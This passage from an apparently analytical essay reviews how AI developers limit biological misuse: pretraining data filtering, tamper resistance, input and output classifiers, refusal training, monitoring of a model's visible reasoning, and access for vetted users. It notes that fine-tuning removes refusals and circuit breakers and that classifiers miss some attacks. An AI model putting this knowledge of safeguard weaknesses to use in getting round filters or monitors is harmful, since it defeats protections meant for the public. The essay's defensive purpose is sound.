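The remaining defense is to control how people get access to the model. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The largest open-weight models also need substantial computing power, so many people will use them through a hosting company, which can check identities and monitor use. Neither measure restricts someone who has the weights and the hardware to run them.

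A removable layer of defense is less of a problem if it is hard to remove. O'Brien and colleagues call for tamper-resistant methods that stop a model from both knowing about a subject and reasoning about it. Glarou and Jaggi applied suppression during pretraining on filtered text. Undoing it took more than twenty times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone, but they did not test whether the model could still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt.

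### Hosted models

A company that runs its own model is much better placed to cover the gap. Everything a user supplies passes through its servers, and users cannot remove circuit breaking by fine-tuning unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

The company can also use an input classifier, which estimates whether the prompt concerns forbidden material, and an output classifier, which does the same for the answer. Hazardous text in the prompt is in one respect easier to catch than hazardous knowledge in the weights, because the text itself passes through the input classifier. When the prompt contains only premises that look harmless, the output classifier has to catch the hazardous conclusion the model draws from them.

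The company can also control search tools by choosing which sources they can reach and screening the results before the model reads them. In the April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta's assistant complied with only 1.1% of disallowed requests designed to misuse search. The underlying model, Muse Spark, also filtered harmful content out of tool results better than competing models did. These figures cover disallowed content in general, so they are only weak evidence about biology in particular. Controlling the search tool also doesn't stop a user from pasting in a hazardous document.

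Classifiers fail too. O'Brien and colleagues expect them to reduce successful attacks considerably but never stop all of them. Classifiers also protect only the conversations they run on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers were not running on the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

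The best argument for filtering a hosted model as well is that, when a classifier misses a request, a filtered model can mostly work only with what the user supplied, while an unfiltered one can reveal whatever it knows.

### Refusals and visible reasoning

Refusal training could in principle cover text supplied in a prompt, because a refusal depends on the subject of a request and not on where the facts come from. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested whether chat models with 1.8 billion parameters can learn to refuse questions on a subject they have never seen. The researchers trained each model to refuse common health questions and to answer everyday requests normally, then tested it on new examples of both.

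The outcome depended on the filter. Models trained on text with every medical token replaced by a placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of everyday requests. A model trained without medical documents generalised poorly and refused everyday requests almost as often as health questions. EleutherAI's approach also removes whole documents, so it may have the same problem, although the subject and the size of the models were different.

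Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. These models were good at separating medical text from other text but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. A developer could teach such a model to refuse medicine as a whole but would have trouble making it refuse only one branch. A pasted medical passage is full of words unfamiliar to the model and might trigger the same refusal, though this is a guess because the experiment did not include supplied passages. Refusal training is also easy to remove by fine-tuning, so it mainly protects hosted models.

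Rathi and Radford did not test their argument that a filtered model has to reason more openly and so gives monitors more to read. The argument is plausible when the model has to piece an answer together from several documents, but weak when a passage states the answer, since copying a sentence takes hardly any reasoning. A direct test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same documents and tasks, and compare how often the same monitor catches each.

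### Giving the knowledge back to trusted users

Biology that could help an attacker is often useful to vaccine researchers, so a developer may not want to withhold it from everyone. O'Brien and colleagues propose databases for trusted users, which would work because filtering does not stop a model from using knowledge given in its prompt. The company hosting the model could correct or withdraw a document without retraining the model, and someone who stole the weights would not get the databases.

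The proposal conflicts with circuit breaking, which would stop the model from using the databases. A company might avoid this conflict by running the circuit-breaking adapters for the general public and switching them off for trusted users, but O'Brien and colleagues do not describe such a system. It is also uncertain how well a filtered model would serve a specialist, who would need much more than answers about single abstracts.

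Rathi and Radford suggest keeping two models instead, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. They found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could make the second model by adding the missing material back later rather than training from scratch. This would be reasonably cheap for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker.

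Either plan needs to separate what to remove, what to restrict and what to leave alone. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) define these groups with 542 test questions written by specialists. They recommend that developers exclude the narrowest and most dangerous topics from training data and refuse to answer general users' questions about them, reserve a wider set of dual-use research for verified scientists, and always answer questions about the rest of biology. The databases that O'Brien and colleagues have in mind would fit the middle group.

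OpenAI already restricts access to a biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, without having filtered hazardous knowledge out of its pretraining data. OpenAI trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies primarily on controlling who may use it. Because the knowledge is in the weights, safety depends on vetting users well and keeping the weights secure.

### What developers disclose

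Large developers now describe layered safeguards that include data filtering, but they say far more about the other layers. Meta writes that its protections for Muse Spark start with filtering the data the model learns from. Yet the model scored 88.4% on the original WMDP-Bio, and Meta judged that without safeguards it would reach the company's "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the next version with its competitors:

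| Model | WMDP-Bio score | BioTIER refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.4% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 94.9% |

Meta gives no WMDP-Bio score for Claude because Claude refused too many of the questions. The other three models have about the same level of knowledge but differ enormously in what they refuse. Any filtering Meta did left in the proxy knowledge that EleutherAI's filter targeted, and the protection visible in these figures comes from refusals. Meta may have filtered out narrower and more dangerous material that WMDP-Bio does not measure. Marshall and colleagues designed BioTIER to test direct questions about a topic, so a high refusal score does not show how a system handles a question that comes with a document containing the answer.

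OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) follows a similar pattern. It describes the data filtering in a few general sentences, whose only specific example of harmful content is sexual material involving minors. The deployment safeguards get much more detail:

- Classifiers read the activations of the two larger models in the family and can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is producing it.
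- Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output in real time.
- Automated monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations.
- OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biological abilities for trusted users.

These layers have to restrict considerable biology capability. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the model highly capable on all of the organisation's biology benchmarks. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the training text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", which does not show whether the filtering covered biology.

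Meta says it withholds the full details of its safeguards to avoid weakening them. This is a fair reason to withhold details about classifiers, which attackers can study and learn to evade, but a less convincing one for withholding how much filtering changed a model's scores.
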